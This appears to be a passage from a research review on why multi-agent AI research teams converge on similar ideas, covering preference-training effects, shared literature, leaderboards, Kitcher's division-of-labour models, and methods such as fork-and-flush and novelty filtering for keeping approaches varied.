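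Detailed ideas can still be valuable. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used agents to improve recommendation systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. On their own, the agents mostly adjusted settings, changed training procedures and combined models. When the researchers supplied ideas from recent papers or human experts, the agents did 13.35% better than with their own ideas. The agents had no internet access, so the supplied ideas could contain information they had no way to look up.

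In August, by contrast, every team could search the web and read the prepared survey. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy team that had no internet access, its score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. If the survey helps that much, the unguided teams already had most of what a human proposal could offer. But this compares only one run with the survey to one without, and the researchers say repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these 8.7 percentage points.

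The survey could explain why human proposals didn't raise the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the teams converged. All five agents read the same survey, which might have made them converge. But the April agents shared all their findings and code, and the directed ones still didn't converge.

Newer models may also need less help, since the August agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and the April agents ran Claude Opus 4.6. Neither study ran both models on the same problem. Tian and colleagues found outside ideas useful in a study that included Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

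The difference between the problems matters more. *AIM* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that broad coverage helps more when only a few of many plausible directions are good. That fits the April problem, where tuning published methods had recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The August failures were well studied, and a team could often start from a published method that worked.

The right approach can matter a lot, as it did for sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues restricted one team to supervised fine-tuning, its best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. The figure rose to 18.7% when they also allowed a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match its own better answers, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. These are single runs, but the differences are large. A team that divided its time evenly among many kinds of training would have spent much of it on weak ones.

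However, agents may settle on a recipe before they know that it is good. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents working on model training all chose the same main dataset within the first hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. Even on sycophancy, the agents' favourite approach left almost three quarters of the gap open. Chen and colleagues got a higher score there when they accepted only unusual ideas.

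The April result could be due to chance, since it rests on one team per condition. The August results are more secure, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. If the scores of similar teams have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of seven teams has a standard error of about 5 points, so a real gain of 5 points would usually go undetected. With 30 teams per condition, the standard error falls to about 2.6 points, provided that teams are compared within each failure.

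The August teams with five ideas converged even though they started out more varied, so a narrow start can't be the only cause of convergence. The guided teams that shared an idea did no better than the unguided ones, so having a human choose the direction isn't enough to raise scores on these problems. The form of the guidance, the survey, the model and the problem all changed between April and August, so their effects can't be separated. The most plausible explanation is that vague directions last longer than specific proposals, and that lasting variety helps more on a problem without a good published method, but nobody has tested either claim directly.

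### An experiment that would decide

The most useful next step would be to give vague directions to teams in the August setup. Some teams would get a short direction for each agent, others a detailed proposal for each, and others nothing, all with the same model and survey. The researchers should include jailbreaks and at least one problem on which agents normally keep exploring, such as privacy violation.

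If the vague directions kept the teams varied and raised their scores, the form of the guidance would be the main reason for the difference between April and August. If the teams stayed varied but scored no higher, variety would be worth less on these problems. If the teams converged despite the vague directions, something else in the setup would be the cause, and the researchers could run the same teams without the survey or with the older model.

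This would be fairly cheap. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, plus the computing. Repeating the April experiment would cost more but is also necessary, because running more August teams can't show whether April's large gap was luck. The repeats should include detailed human proposals, to test whether they help on a problem where published methods do poorly.

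Even then, the experiment would not show whether the directions have to come from people. Neither the April nor the August study compared human directions with equally short and vague ones written by a model. Adding teams with model-written directions would test this. If those teams did as well as the teams with human directions, people could leave the choice of direction to the agents too.

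## Why do agents settle on the same ideas?

A team's ideas may be narrow from the first proposals, or they may start out varied and narrow as the team works. The jailbreak teams in August showed some of both patterns. A shared model and a shared literature can explain a narrow start. Later narrowing needs a cause that acts during the run, such as reading other agents' results, building up a conversation history, or seeing scores.

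### Nine draws from one distribution

Agents that run the same model with the same prompt are repeated draws from one probability distribution, so their first ideas differ only by chance. Suppose nine agents each pick one of eleven families without seeing what the others pick. If family i has probability pᵢ, then n agents cover on average

Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

families. When all eleven are equally likely, nine agents cover about 6.3. If one family has probability 0.6 and the other ten have 0.04 each, they cover about 4.1.

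A hundred independent agents with the same skewed preferences would cover about 10.8 families, so adding agents restores coverage but doesn't remove the skew. About 60 of them would still work on the favourite, and each of the other families would get about four. The entropy of their choices would stay near 2.3 bits, compared with 3.46 for an even spread.

Researchers have seen a similar effect when people write with a model's help. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, describe a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers helped by GPT-4 wrote more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar 2024 result for essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences.

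### How preference training can sharpen a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives a base model. Developers then usually train it on example answers and on human preferences, by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward for answer y to prompt x as

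r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. Training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the base model's probability raised to a power greater than one, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones.

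Suppose a base model gives one method family a probability of 0.28 and each of the other ten 0.072, and all eleven are equally promising. With γ = 2, the squared probabilities are 0.078 and 0.0052. Rescaling so that all eleven add up to one gives 0.60 and 0.04, the skewed distribution in the earlier example. Nine independent agents would cover 5.8 families on average before the training and 4.1 after it.

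*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the answer with the higher base-model probability more helpful, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it sharpens a model. Typical answers may also be easier to follow, which would be a good reason to prefer them.

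Other work also points to the later stages of training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the odds favoured that option by over a million to one (more than 14 nats), and doubling the temperature would still leave them at about 1,100 to one. This may partly explain why a higher temperature did so little for the research loop that He and colleagues studied.

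Preference training is only part of the explanation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that models' stylistic conventions first appear during training on example answers, and that preference training changes some of them without making everything more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are more varied than the human data they are supposed to match.

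If training hides variety instead of destroying it, a different prompt should bring some of it back. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The gain may come from asking for several answers rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. In one comparison using GPT-4o, up to 100 answers covered 87% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for probabilities and 93% when it didn't.

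This evidence comes mostly from stories, jokes and short factual questions. For research, the closest evidence is the skewed pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance for the April study. The skew is consistent with agents drawing ideas from a shared distribution, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced that distribution. Researchers could test this by asking a base model and its preference-trained version to propose ideas for the same problem. If the two sets of ideas were equally narrow, preference training would not be the cause.

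### Do different models have different favourites?

A team could run several models instead of copies of one, but this makes ideas more diverse only if the models' preferences differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Within a model, the average cosine similarity of the answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

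Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, as a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike than that. From the original answers, they picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

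Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled the ideas themselves. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. This resembles the skewed distribution in the coverage example. But people often compare time to a river too, and neither study measured how often they do.

Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven developers. One test asked for unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a book. Single answers from models and people were about equally original, but the models' answers were more alike, with an average distance between two respondents of 0.459, compared with 0.738 for people. The gap halved when the researchers compared only one-word answers (0.708 against 0.850), which suggests that much of it came from phrasing. The remaining gap is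 harder to attribute to phrasing. Five models from Meta's Llama family were also about as varied as the seven from different developers.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) offers some likely reasons why different models give similar answers: developers train them on overlapping web text, use the same objective of predicting the next token, and follow similar procedures afterwards. However, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* finds that between 2024 and 2026 each model's answers became more similar to its own other answers, but not to those of other models. A team of different models may therefore have a larger advantage over copies of one model than it did when Wenger and Kenett ran their tests.

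### A shared literature

Agents working on the same problem usually find the same papers, and those papers often favour one method. Each agent can then make a reasonable choice independently and still end up with the same approach as the others. This happened in the August sycophancy run, where nearly every method built on one published technique.

Agents can settle on the same ideas without looking anything up, because a language model has already learned from many papers in training. On one task, He and colleagues measured how similar descriptions of their agent's changes were to commonly published machine-learning text. Similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.72 over the run, while the variety of changes fell. This is consistent with the agent increasingly falling back on familiar methods, though He and colleagues note that the measure can't establish that it was retrieving them. These methods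 may also be standard because they work.

This makes it hard to separate the literature's influence from the model's. A model still remembers papers when it isn't given a survey, so a team that converged without one could still be following the literature. Giving each agent a different part of the survey would be more informative. If the agents' first ideas were as similar as when they all read the same survey, the papers they had just read could not be the main reason.

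### Agents that read one another

More agents restore coverage only if they choose independently, which a shared forum prevents. In the skewed example, suppose every agent after the first copies an earlier agent's family nine times out of ten and otherwise makes its own choice. A hundred agents then make only about eleven independent choices and cover about 4.5 families, hardly more than nine independent agents do.

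Real agents can see on a leaderboard which approach scores best, so they copy that one rather than a random one. In the dashcam experiment, Li measured how much the two agents' choices differed. The difference jumped to 0.48 when the second agent started, then fell to about 0.13 as both moved to V-JEPA 2. Li attributes this convergence to the shared leaderboard. However, V-JEPA 2 was probably the best model available, so both agents might have chosen it even without seeing each other's results.

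Chen, Tong and colleagues made the most detailed study of how agents interact. Each group of agents, usually three, discussed a machine-learning topic for several rounds and then wrote one research proposal. For each experimental setting, the researchers ran 50 separate groups on each of 20 topics, which gave 1,000 proposals per setting and more than 10,000 overall. Most agents used the model DeepSeek-V3. The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas.

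The groups could not read each other's discussions, so a low score means that independent conversations ended in similar proposals, not that agents copied from a forum. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about research teams like those in April and August.

The researchers compared five kinds of group by changing the roles in the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 also rated a sample of the proposals out of ten:

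| Roles in the group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers, no distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity, and the transcripts suggest that this happens because collaborators follow the leader's opening. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases of agreement such as "Building on", and phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. Collaborators' turns had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 between turns in the student groups and what the first student had said. In one session on reinforcement learning,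 the leader asked about exploration and scalability, neither collaborator suggested anything else, and the final proposal combined those two topics.

Deference explains why a group stays close to its leader's opening idea, but separate groups end up alike only if their leaders also open with similar ideas. Those leaders all ran on the same model, so the distribution they drew ideas from is still part of the explanation.

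The evidence that authority itself reduces variety is also weaker than the transcripts suggest. When the researchers pooled all topics, groups with a leader were more varied than groups with no distinct roles. The results within each topic are inconsistent. One appendix reverses the order (2.29 with a leader, 3.09 without distinct roles), but the differences reported in another imply only 1.66 for the groups without roles. In another test with no hierarchy, agents described as senior produced slightly more varied proposals than those described as junior, and directive wording made no significant difference. The roles in a prompt clearly matter, but the study doesn't establish whether authority is the reason.

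Larger groups added little variety but didn't reduce it. The Vendi score rose slightly, from 3.09 in groups of three to 3.32 in groups of seven. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and interpret the resulting fall, from 1.03 to 0.47, as growing overlap between agents. But a group writes one proposal whatever its size, so there is no reason to expect seven agents to produce more than twice the variety of three. Even if the score had not changed, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44.

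The researchers also borrowed a technique from human brainstorming, in which agents write their first contributions without seeing each other's. These discussions started out more diverse than standard ones, but their final proposals were less varied than when agents could see everything from the beginning (2.67 against 3.13 with DeepSeek-V3, and 2.53 against 2.82 with GPT-5.1). The difference almost disappeared when the agents had the role of first-year students. The blind-writing groups also had a leader who joined near the end, which may also have affected the results. These results don't support a general rule that seeing less of each other's work makes agents' ideas more varied.

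Chen, Tong and colleagues report that stronger and more heavily aligned models produce better but less varied ideas. In their clearest comparison, GPT-5.1 scored 1.66 for diversity and DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.09, both in groups of experts from different fields. But elsewhere they give 3.09 as the score for DeepSeek-V3 groups without distinct roles, and 2.20 as the score for the expert groups. Using 2.20 reduces the gap from the 46% they report to 24%. In student groups the two models scored 2.87 and 2.76, with no significant difference, so a stronger model doesn't always produce less varied ideas.

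Mixing models had a more consistent effect. Student groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. An earlier test on five topics found no gain for student groups, but it compared only 25 proposals per topic from the mixed groups with 50 from the single model. This probably lowered the mixed groups' relative score, because the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of proposals. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the structure of the interaction rather than the models, but the gain from mixing models suggests that both contribute.

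The April experiment also shows that agents can share everything without converging if each has its own direction. Sharing probably does the most harm when agents have no other reason to differ. Researchers could measure its effect directly by running the same undirected team with the forum on and off. If the team's ideas narrowed just as fast without the forum, copying would not explain the fall in diversity. There is some reason to expect this result, because a separate team at Arcadia Impact arrived at strategies equivalent to those of the original agents.

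### An agent's own history

A single agent can also get stuck on one approach, even with no other agents to copy. A language model generates each new message from the text already in its conversation. After a long run, much of that text consists of the agent's own arguments for its current approach, so its next idea is likely to continue from them.

Cai and colleagues tested this by periodically clearing the agent's conversation while keeping all its files. The agent could still use its best program but no longer saw the reasoning behind it. Across 11 tasks, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1. Software that regularly shortened the history was not enough to prevent runs from staying in one idea basin, perhaps because a summary preserves the main line of thought.

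The improvement in scores is only indirect evidence that the ideas became more varied, because a long history can also lower scores by filling the conversation with outdated or irrelevant details. Clearing the conversation also removes only some of the agent's past, since the saved code can also lead the agent to keep working on the same approach.

Agents can converge without a conversation history. The August agents began every cycle with an empty conversation, and most of the teams still converged, though their notes and the leaderboard may have had a similar effect to a history.

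### The pull of the score

An agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score favours small adjustments to a method that already works. Suppose it has tuned a method to a score of 70. A new approach scores 62 on the first attempt but would reach 80 after the same amount of tuning. The agent discards the new approach, then keeps a small adjustment that raises the old one to 71. The better the current method becomes, the harder it is for an untuned alternative to beat it.

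This explains why a team may explore at first and narrow later, as most teams did in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. A skewed model or a shared literature would make the first ideas similar but wouldn't by itself reduce diversity later. The forum could also reduce it, and in these teams it acted together with the score, because every agent could see on the leaderboard which method to refine.

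A score doesn't always have this effect. Three of the August teams kept exploring to the end under the same kind of scoring. Perhaps several of their approaches worked about equally well, so none got far enough ahead to discourage the agents from trying others. In Li's experiment, entropy fell from about 2.8 bits to 0.8 as the agents converged on V-JEPA 2, then rose to 3.8. The agents were still trying to improve their score, but the system reserved part of its budget for different ideas, and Li credits this reserve with the second round of exploration.

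## Does variety improve results, and what keeps it up?

Whether a team loses anything by narrowing depends on what the abandoned approaches could have achieved. Philosophers of science studied this problem in human research long before AI agents existed. Their models suggest when a group should divide its effort among approaches, and the experiments on agents partly support them.

### Dividing work between two methods

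Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chooses it. If the structure can be found only by model-building, they all fail. A choice that makes sense for each researcher can therefore be bad for the group. Kitcher thought geology benefited when Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, despite apparently strong physical arguments against it.

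In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the highest chance the method could reach with unlimited workers, and k is how quickly the chance approaches p as workers are added. If k is ln 2, or about 0.69, each added worker halves the remaining gap to p.

Suppose a team has nine agents, method A has a ceiling of 0.6, and method B has a ceiling of 0.3. One agent on A has a 0.30 chance of success, two have 0.45, and all nine have 0.60. If six work on A and three on B, A's chance is 0.591 and B's is 0.263. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

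1 − (1 − 0.591)(1 − 0.263) = 0.70

The last three agents add less than 0.01 to the team's chance if they work on A, and about 0.11 if they work on B. Moving one agent to B would raise the chance to 0.66. The exact split matters much less, since five on A and four on B also gives 0.70.

Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. He found that a group should then divide whenever

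ln p_A − ln p_B < kN

where N is the number of workers. In the example, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 6.24. Dividing pays when the weaker method is not too far behind, the group is large, or extra workers quickly bring a method near its ceiling. If each agent removed only 5% of the shortfall instead of half, the right side would be 0.46, and all nine should work on A.

The example also assumes that the methods fail for different reasons. If B could work only when A did, the six-three split would succeed 59% of the time, slightly less often than putting all nine agents on A. Agents running the same model risk violating this assumption, because two approaches that look different may depend on the same mistaken premise.

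Some methods also need a critical mass of workers before they produce much. Kitcher gives a second formula for these, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If each method needed all nine agents to reach its ceiling, the six-three split would succeed only 49% of the time. If a smaller group were enough, dividing the agents could still help, but several would have to move together because one alone would achieve very little. Kitcher suggests that laboratories make this easier, since a director can move a whole group at once.

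Kitcher argues that ambition would lead some people to work on B. If there is a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, then with all nine people on A, each has a 0.067 chance of the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have a 0.15 chance. People gain by moving until there are six on A and three on B. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens similarly explains the custom of rewarding only the first discoverer as a way to spread effort efficiently over research programmes. Agents on a team don't compete for a prize like this. Their leaderboard shows which method is ahead, but it doesn't make a method less attractive when many agents are already using it.

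The scientists in Kitcher's model need to know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it. On a research page titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. This criticism is less serious for agent teams, because a person can assign agents to methods. But that person still has to guess each method's ceiling, and a bad enough guess would waste agents. If B's ceiling were 0.02 instead of 0.3, moving three agents to it would slightly lower the team's chance of success.

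### How much should a team share?

Researchers who work independently at first may converge once they see each other's results. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) discusses models by Kevin Zollman in which a group with fewer communication links is sometimes more likely to reach the right answer. In these models, researchers test the theory that currently looks best to them and share the results. A few unlucky results can make the better theory look worse. If everyone sees those results, everyone drops the theory, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. With fewer links, some researchers don't see them and keep testing the theory.

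The variety has to be temporary, though. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps researchers pursuing different approaches can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In Zollman's models, researchers who have both limited information and very stubborn beliefs may never agree.

In their August study, Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by removing the forum and leaderboard from one sycophancy team, so that its five agents worked without seeing each other's results. After 150 methods, the team's best had closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the team that shared results. This doesn't fit the idea that agents do better when they see less of each other's work, but each setup was run only once, and the difference is within the usual variation between runs.

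Zollman's models also leave out a benefit of sharing. The researchers in them share only evidence, whereas agents on a forum also share working code. An isolated agent may decide more independently what to try, but it has to build everything itself. A team could get some of both benefits by sharing code while hiding the ranking for the first few cycles.

### Varied first drafts in machine-learning competitions

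*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025), from Meta, is the largest study of variety and performance. It covers about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent has 24 hours to train a model for each competition, and it earns a medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human entrants. It drafts up to five solutions, then debugs and improves them. The researchers sorted the drafts by the kind of model the agent planned to train, such as a decision tree or a convolutional network, and measured variety as the entropy of that distribution.

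Agents with more varied drafts tended to win more medals. The best performers ran on OpenAI's o3 and two gpt-oss models, and used an average of 3.5 kinds of model in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for agents running on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM. But these two groups of agents form separate clusters, so the correlation largely reflects a difference between stronger and weaker language models. A stronger language model might have more varied ideas and also write better code, even if the variety itself doesn't help win medals.

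The software around the language model affects variety too. When both ran on o3, an agent program called AIDE chose decision trees or convolutional networks for 70% of its drafts, while in another called AIRA, the four most common model types made up 68%.

To test for cause and effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran agents on 22 of the competitions with the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, and changed only the prompt. The normal prompt contains the agent's earlier drafts and instructions to make each new draft different, with a simple one first, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. For the low-diversity prompt, the researchers removed these instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. With the low-diversity prompt, the share of competitions in which an agent's drafts used at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%.

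The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for greedy search, which keeps improving the best solution so far. It fell by 8.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search, which also returns to solutions it has explored less.

About half of that fall came from two competitions on text normalisation, one in English and one in Russian. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use the language model T5, couldn't get it to work and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to use instead. If these two competitions account for exactly half of the fall, the average fall on the other 20 was four or five points.

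Much of the benefit therefore came from protection against code that doesn't work. Suppose an agent can't implement a given model on 30% of tasks. If all five of its drafts use that model, it has no working draft on 30% of tasks. If the drafts use five different models that fail independently, that figure falls to about 0.2%. The reasoning is the same as in Kitcher's example, with failed code in place of a failed method.

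Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this insurance to matter less, and exploring different solutions to matter more, as agents get better at programming. Agents have become much better at programming since that experiment, so the insurance part of the measured effect may already be out of date. The value of exploration is harder to predict, because a more capable agent may also be better at choosing the right approach first.

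The experiment shows that making agents repeat themselves lowers their scores. The researchers only removed variety, so the experiment doesn't show that adding more than usual would raise scores. The prompt change also removed the request to start simple, which may itself be good advice. In a separate test, varying the temperature did not change the medal rate, and only one of the five performance measures improved at higher temperatures.

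### Starting again from the best program

A long run can settle into one idea basin even when its first drafts vary. Cai and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed fork-and-flush to get agents out of these basins. The method copies an agent's work to several new agents ("forking") and clears the conversation history ("flushing").

The researchers first had to find the basins. A language model described what each program did, then compared the descriptions three at a time and ranked the pairs by similarity. An algorithm used up to 6,375 such judgments per task to place the programs on a flat map, with similar programs close together. The researchers held back a fifth of the judgments as a test. The maps reproduced 85% of those held-back judgments, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for assuming that programs from the same run are more alike.

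The basins are clusters on these maps. They were clear on some tasks, such as packing shapes into a small rectangle. On a scheduling task, two clusters overlapped heavily and runs moved freely between them, so Cai and colleagues drew no conclusions about basins there.

Fork-and-flush follows a fixed schedule:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each gets about 6% of the total computing budget.
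2. The agent with the highest score continues alone until the run has used a third of the budget.
3. Four new agents each receive a copy of its files and an empty conversation, along with another 6% of the budget.
4. The best of the four continues alone until the run has used two thirds of the budget, when the branching happens again.
5. The winner of the last round uses whatever budget remains.

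The method uses about 72% of its budget on the 12 branches and discards nine of them. Less than half of the total budget goes into the work that leads to the final program.

Even so, fork-and-flush worked better than spending the whole budget on one agent. Cai and colleagues compared the methods at equal cost on 13 tasks, with budgets of about $60 to $1,000 per run. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, a single run averaged 0.47, and the best of four independent runs averaged 0.54. Four independent runs also explore different approaches, but each has only a quarter of the budget and can't use what the others have built. Variety seems to help more when agents can add it to work they have already done.

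The rescaling makes it hard to tell how much better the programs were. The average raw score rose from 23.7 with a single run to 57.5 with fork-and-flush on a programming-contest problem, and from 72.6 to 72.8 on a problem about placing network relays. Both tasks count equally in the overall average.

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking task with 200 puzzles, where a single run solved 155 on average and fork-and-flush solved 145. The best of four short runs solved 141, so long, uninterrupted work probably helps on this task.

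The researchers also tested each half of the method separately on 11 tasks. Flushing alone reached 0.55, compared with 0.45 for a single run. Forking alone reached 0.57, and both together reached 0.71. Forking was more dependable than flushing, beating a single run on ten of the 11 tasks compared with six. Clearing the conversation probably loses useful information in some cases, and having four branches protects against this because the method can discard any that get worse.

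Some of the improvement came from reaching new basins. In one run on the shape-packing task, three of the four new branches stayed close to where they started. The fourth branch's first submission landed in a different basin, 43 times as far away as a single agent typically moves between submissions. That run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. On a map drawn with another algorithm, the jump was only 10 times the typical step, but it still ended in a different basin.

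In other runs, the score rose even though every branch stayed in the same basin. Part of the benefit may therefore come from choosing the luckiest of four attempts, whether or not their ideas differ. Prompting for variety didn't add to this benefit. In each round, two of the four branches were told to choose a different approach from the current one, and these branches won 46% of 178 rounds, close to the 50% expected by chance.

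Cai and colleagues originally planned to branch only when the score stopped rising. In 15 of 25 early runs, tiny improvements kept delaying the first branch until the budget ran out. Branching on a fixed schedule avoids this problem, and nobody has to decide whether a flat score means that the agent is stuck or has found the best answer. If the current approach is the best, the new branches will fail to beat it, and the team will have lost only the part of the budget used to test them.

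### Accepting only surprising ideas

A team can also reject familiar ideas before spending any computing time on them. Chen and colleagues added a novelty filter to two of their August searches, on sycophancy and power seeking. When an agent proposed a method, another language model searched the web for earlier work and rated how surprising the proposal was from 1 to 100. The rating depended on whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the method, regardless of how complicated it was or how likely it was to work. Only proposals rated above 60 went on to training, but agents could keep submitting new ones.

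The filter raised the winning methods' novelty ratings well above those of the human proposals, which averaged 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the filtered search did better on sycophancy and about equally well on power seeking.

In the audits, a judge rates the model's worst behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. The novel method did better only on power seeking. The novel sycophancy method was barely better than no training, despite its higher benchmark score. It may have improved scores on those benchmarks without reducing sycophancy more generally, but there was only one filtered run per problem, so the result could also be luck.

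The filter also doesn't guarantee variety, because it compares each proposal only with published work. All five agents could settle on the same surprising method, and every proposal would still pass. Comparing proposals with the team's recent attempts would address convergence more directly.

Theoretical work also gives reason for caution. Weisberg and Muldoon modeled science as a search over a landscape with hills of different heights, and argued that researchers who look for new approaches are valuable. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson reply in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search, and the division of cognitive labor* that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. An approach may be unpublished because nobody has thought of it or because people tried it and it didn't work, and a novelty rating can't distinguish the two.

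### Keeping more than one kind of winner

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead of a single best one. A language model changes or combines some of them, an evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the parents of the next generation. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) traces this method from FunSearch, which used it to make discoveries in mathematics, to AlphaEvolve, which extended it to algorithms and computing infrastructure. A more recent system, ShinkaEvolve, is designed to get results from fewer attempts.

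A population can lose its variety if only the highest-scoring programs are used to make new ones, because close variants of one program may soon fill it. Quality-diversity search prevents this by dividing the possible solutions into categories and keeping the best one in each. In the earlier example, score-climbing discarded a new approach that scored 62 because a tuned one had reached 70. Quality-diversity search would keep the new approach as the best in its category, so a later agent could tune it.

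The drawback is that weak categories also take up time. If a team divides its attempts equally among eight method families, only an eighth go to the leading family. How the categories are defined also matters. The search still discards the new approach if the list puts the 62 and the 70 in the same family, and it fills up with near-copies if the list counts every small setting as a family.

The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes one system that uses a varied population to avoid getting stuck when searching for molecules, equations or algorithms. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* compared greedy, tree and evolutionary search on MLE-bench. Performance depended heavily on how well the search procedure fitted the operations the agent used to change its programs, so changing the search procedure isn't enough by itself.

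A more basic objection to any search that selects only on scores is that a low score doesn't show whether the idea was wrong, the code had a bug or the training was too short. The search loses that information when it drops the program, so it may abandon a good idea because of a bug or too little training, or repeat a failed experiment. Lange and colleagues complain that pursuing short-term score gains can reduce agents to flexible tools for tuning settings.

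A system from the company Sakana AI is designed to record the reasons behind its results. One agent writes a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a plan, and a checklist for deciding whether the experiment tested the hypothesis. A second agent writes and runs the code. The system then records separately whether the experiment met the checklist and whether it beat the best score. A low score is evidence against the idea if the experiment met the checklist, but an experiment that failed the checklist may show only that the code was wrong. Agents working in parallel share their conclusions after each cycle.

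The score still decides which program each agent builds on. Sharing reasons might also make a team converge faster, since a convincing explanation of why an approach failed will discourage everyone from trying it. Lange and colleagues include an option to archive and clear the histories and shared memory at regular intervals while keeping the best program. This resembles flushing, but it also removes the notes agents wrote for each other.

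### Roles, models and training

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that larger groups of agents, longer discussions and more varied personas each made research ideas more diverse. More varied critics also made the final proposals more feasible, although GPT-4 was the only judge of quality.

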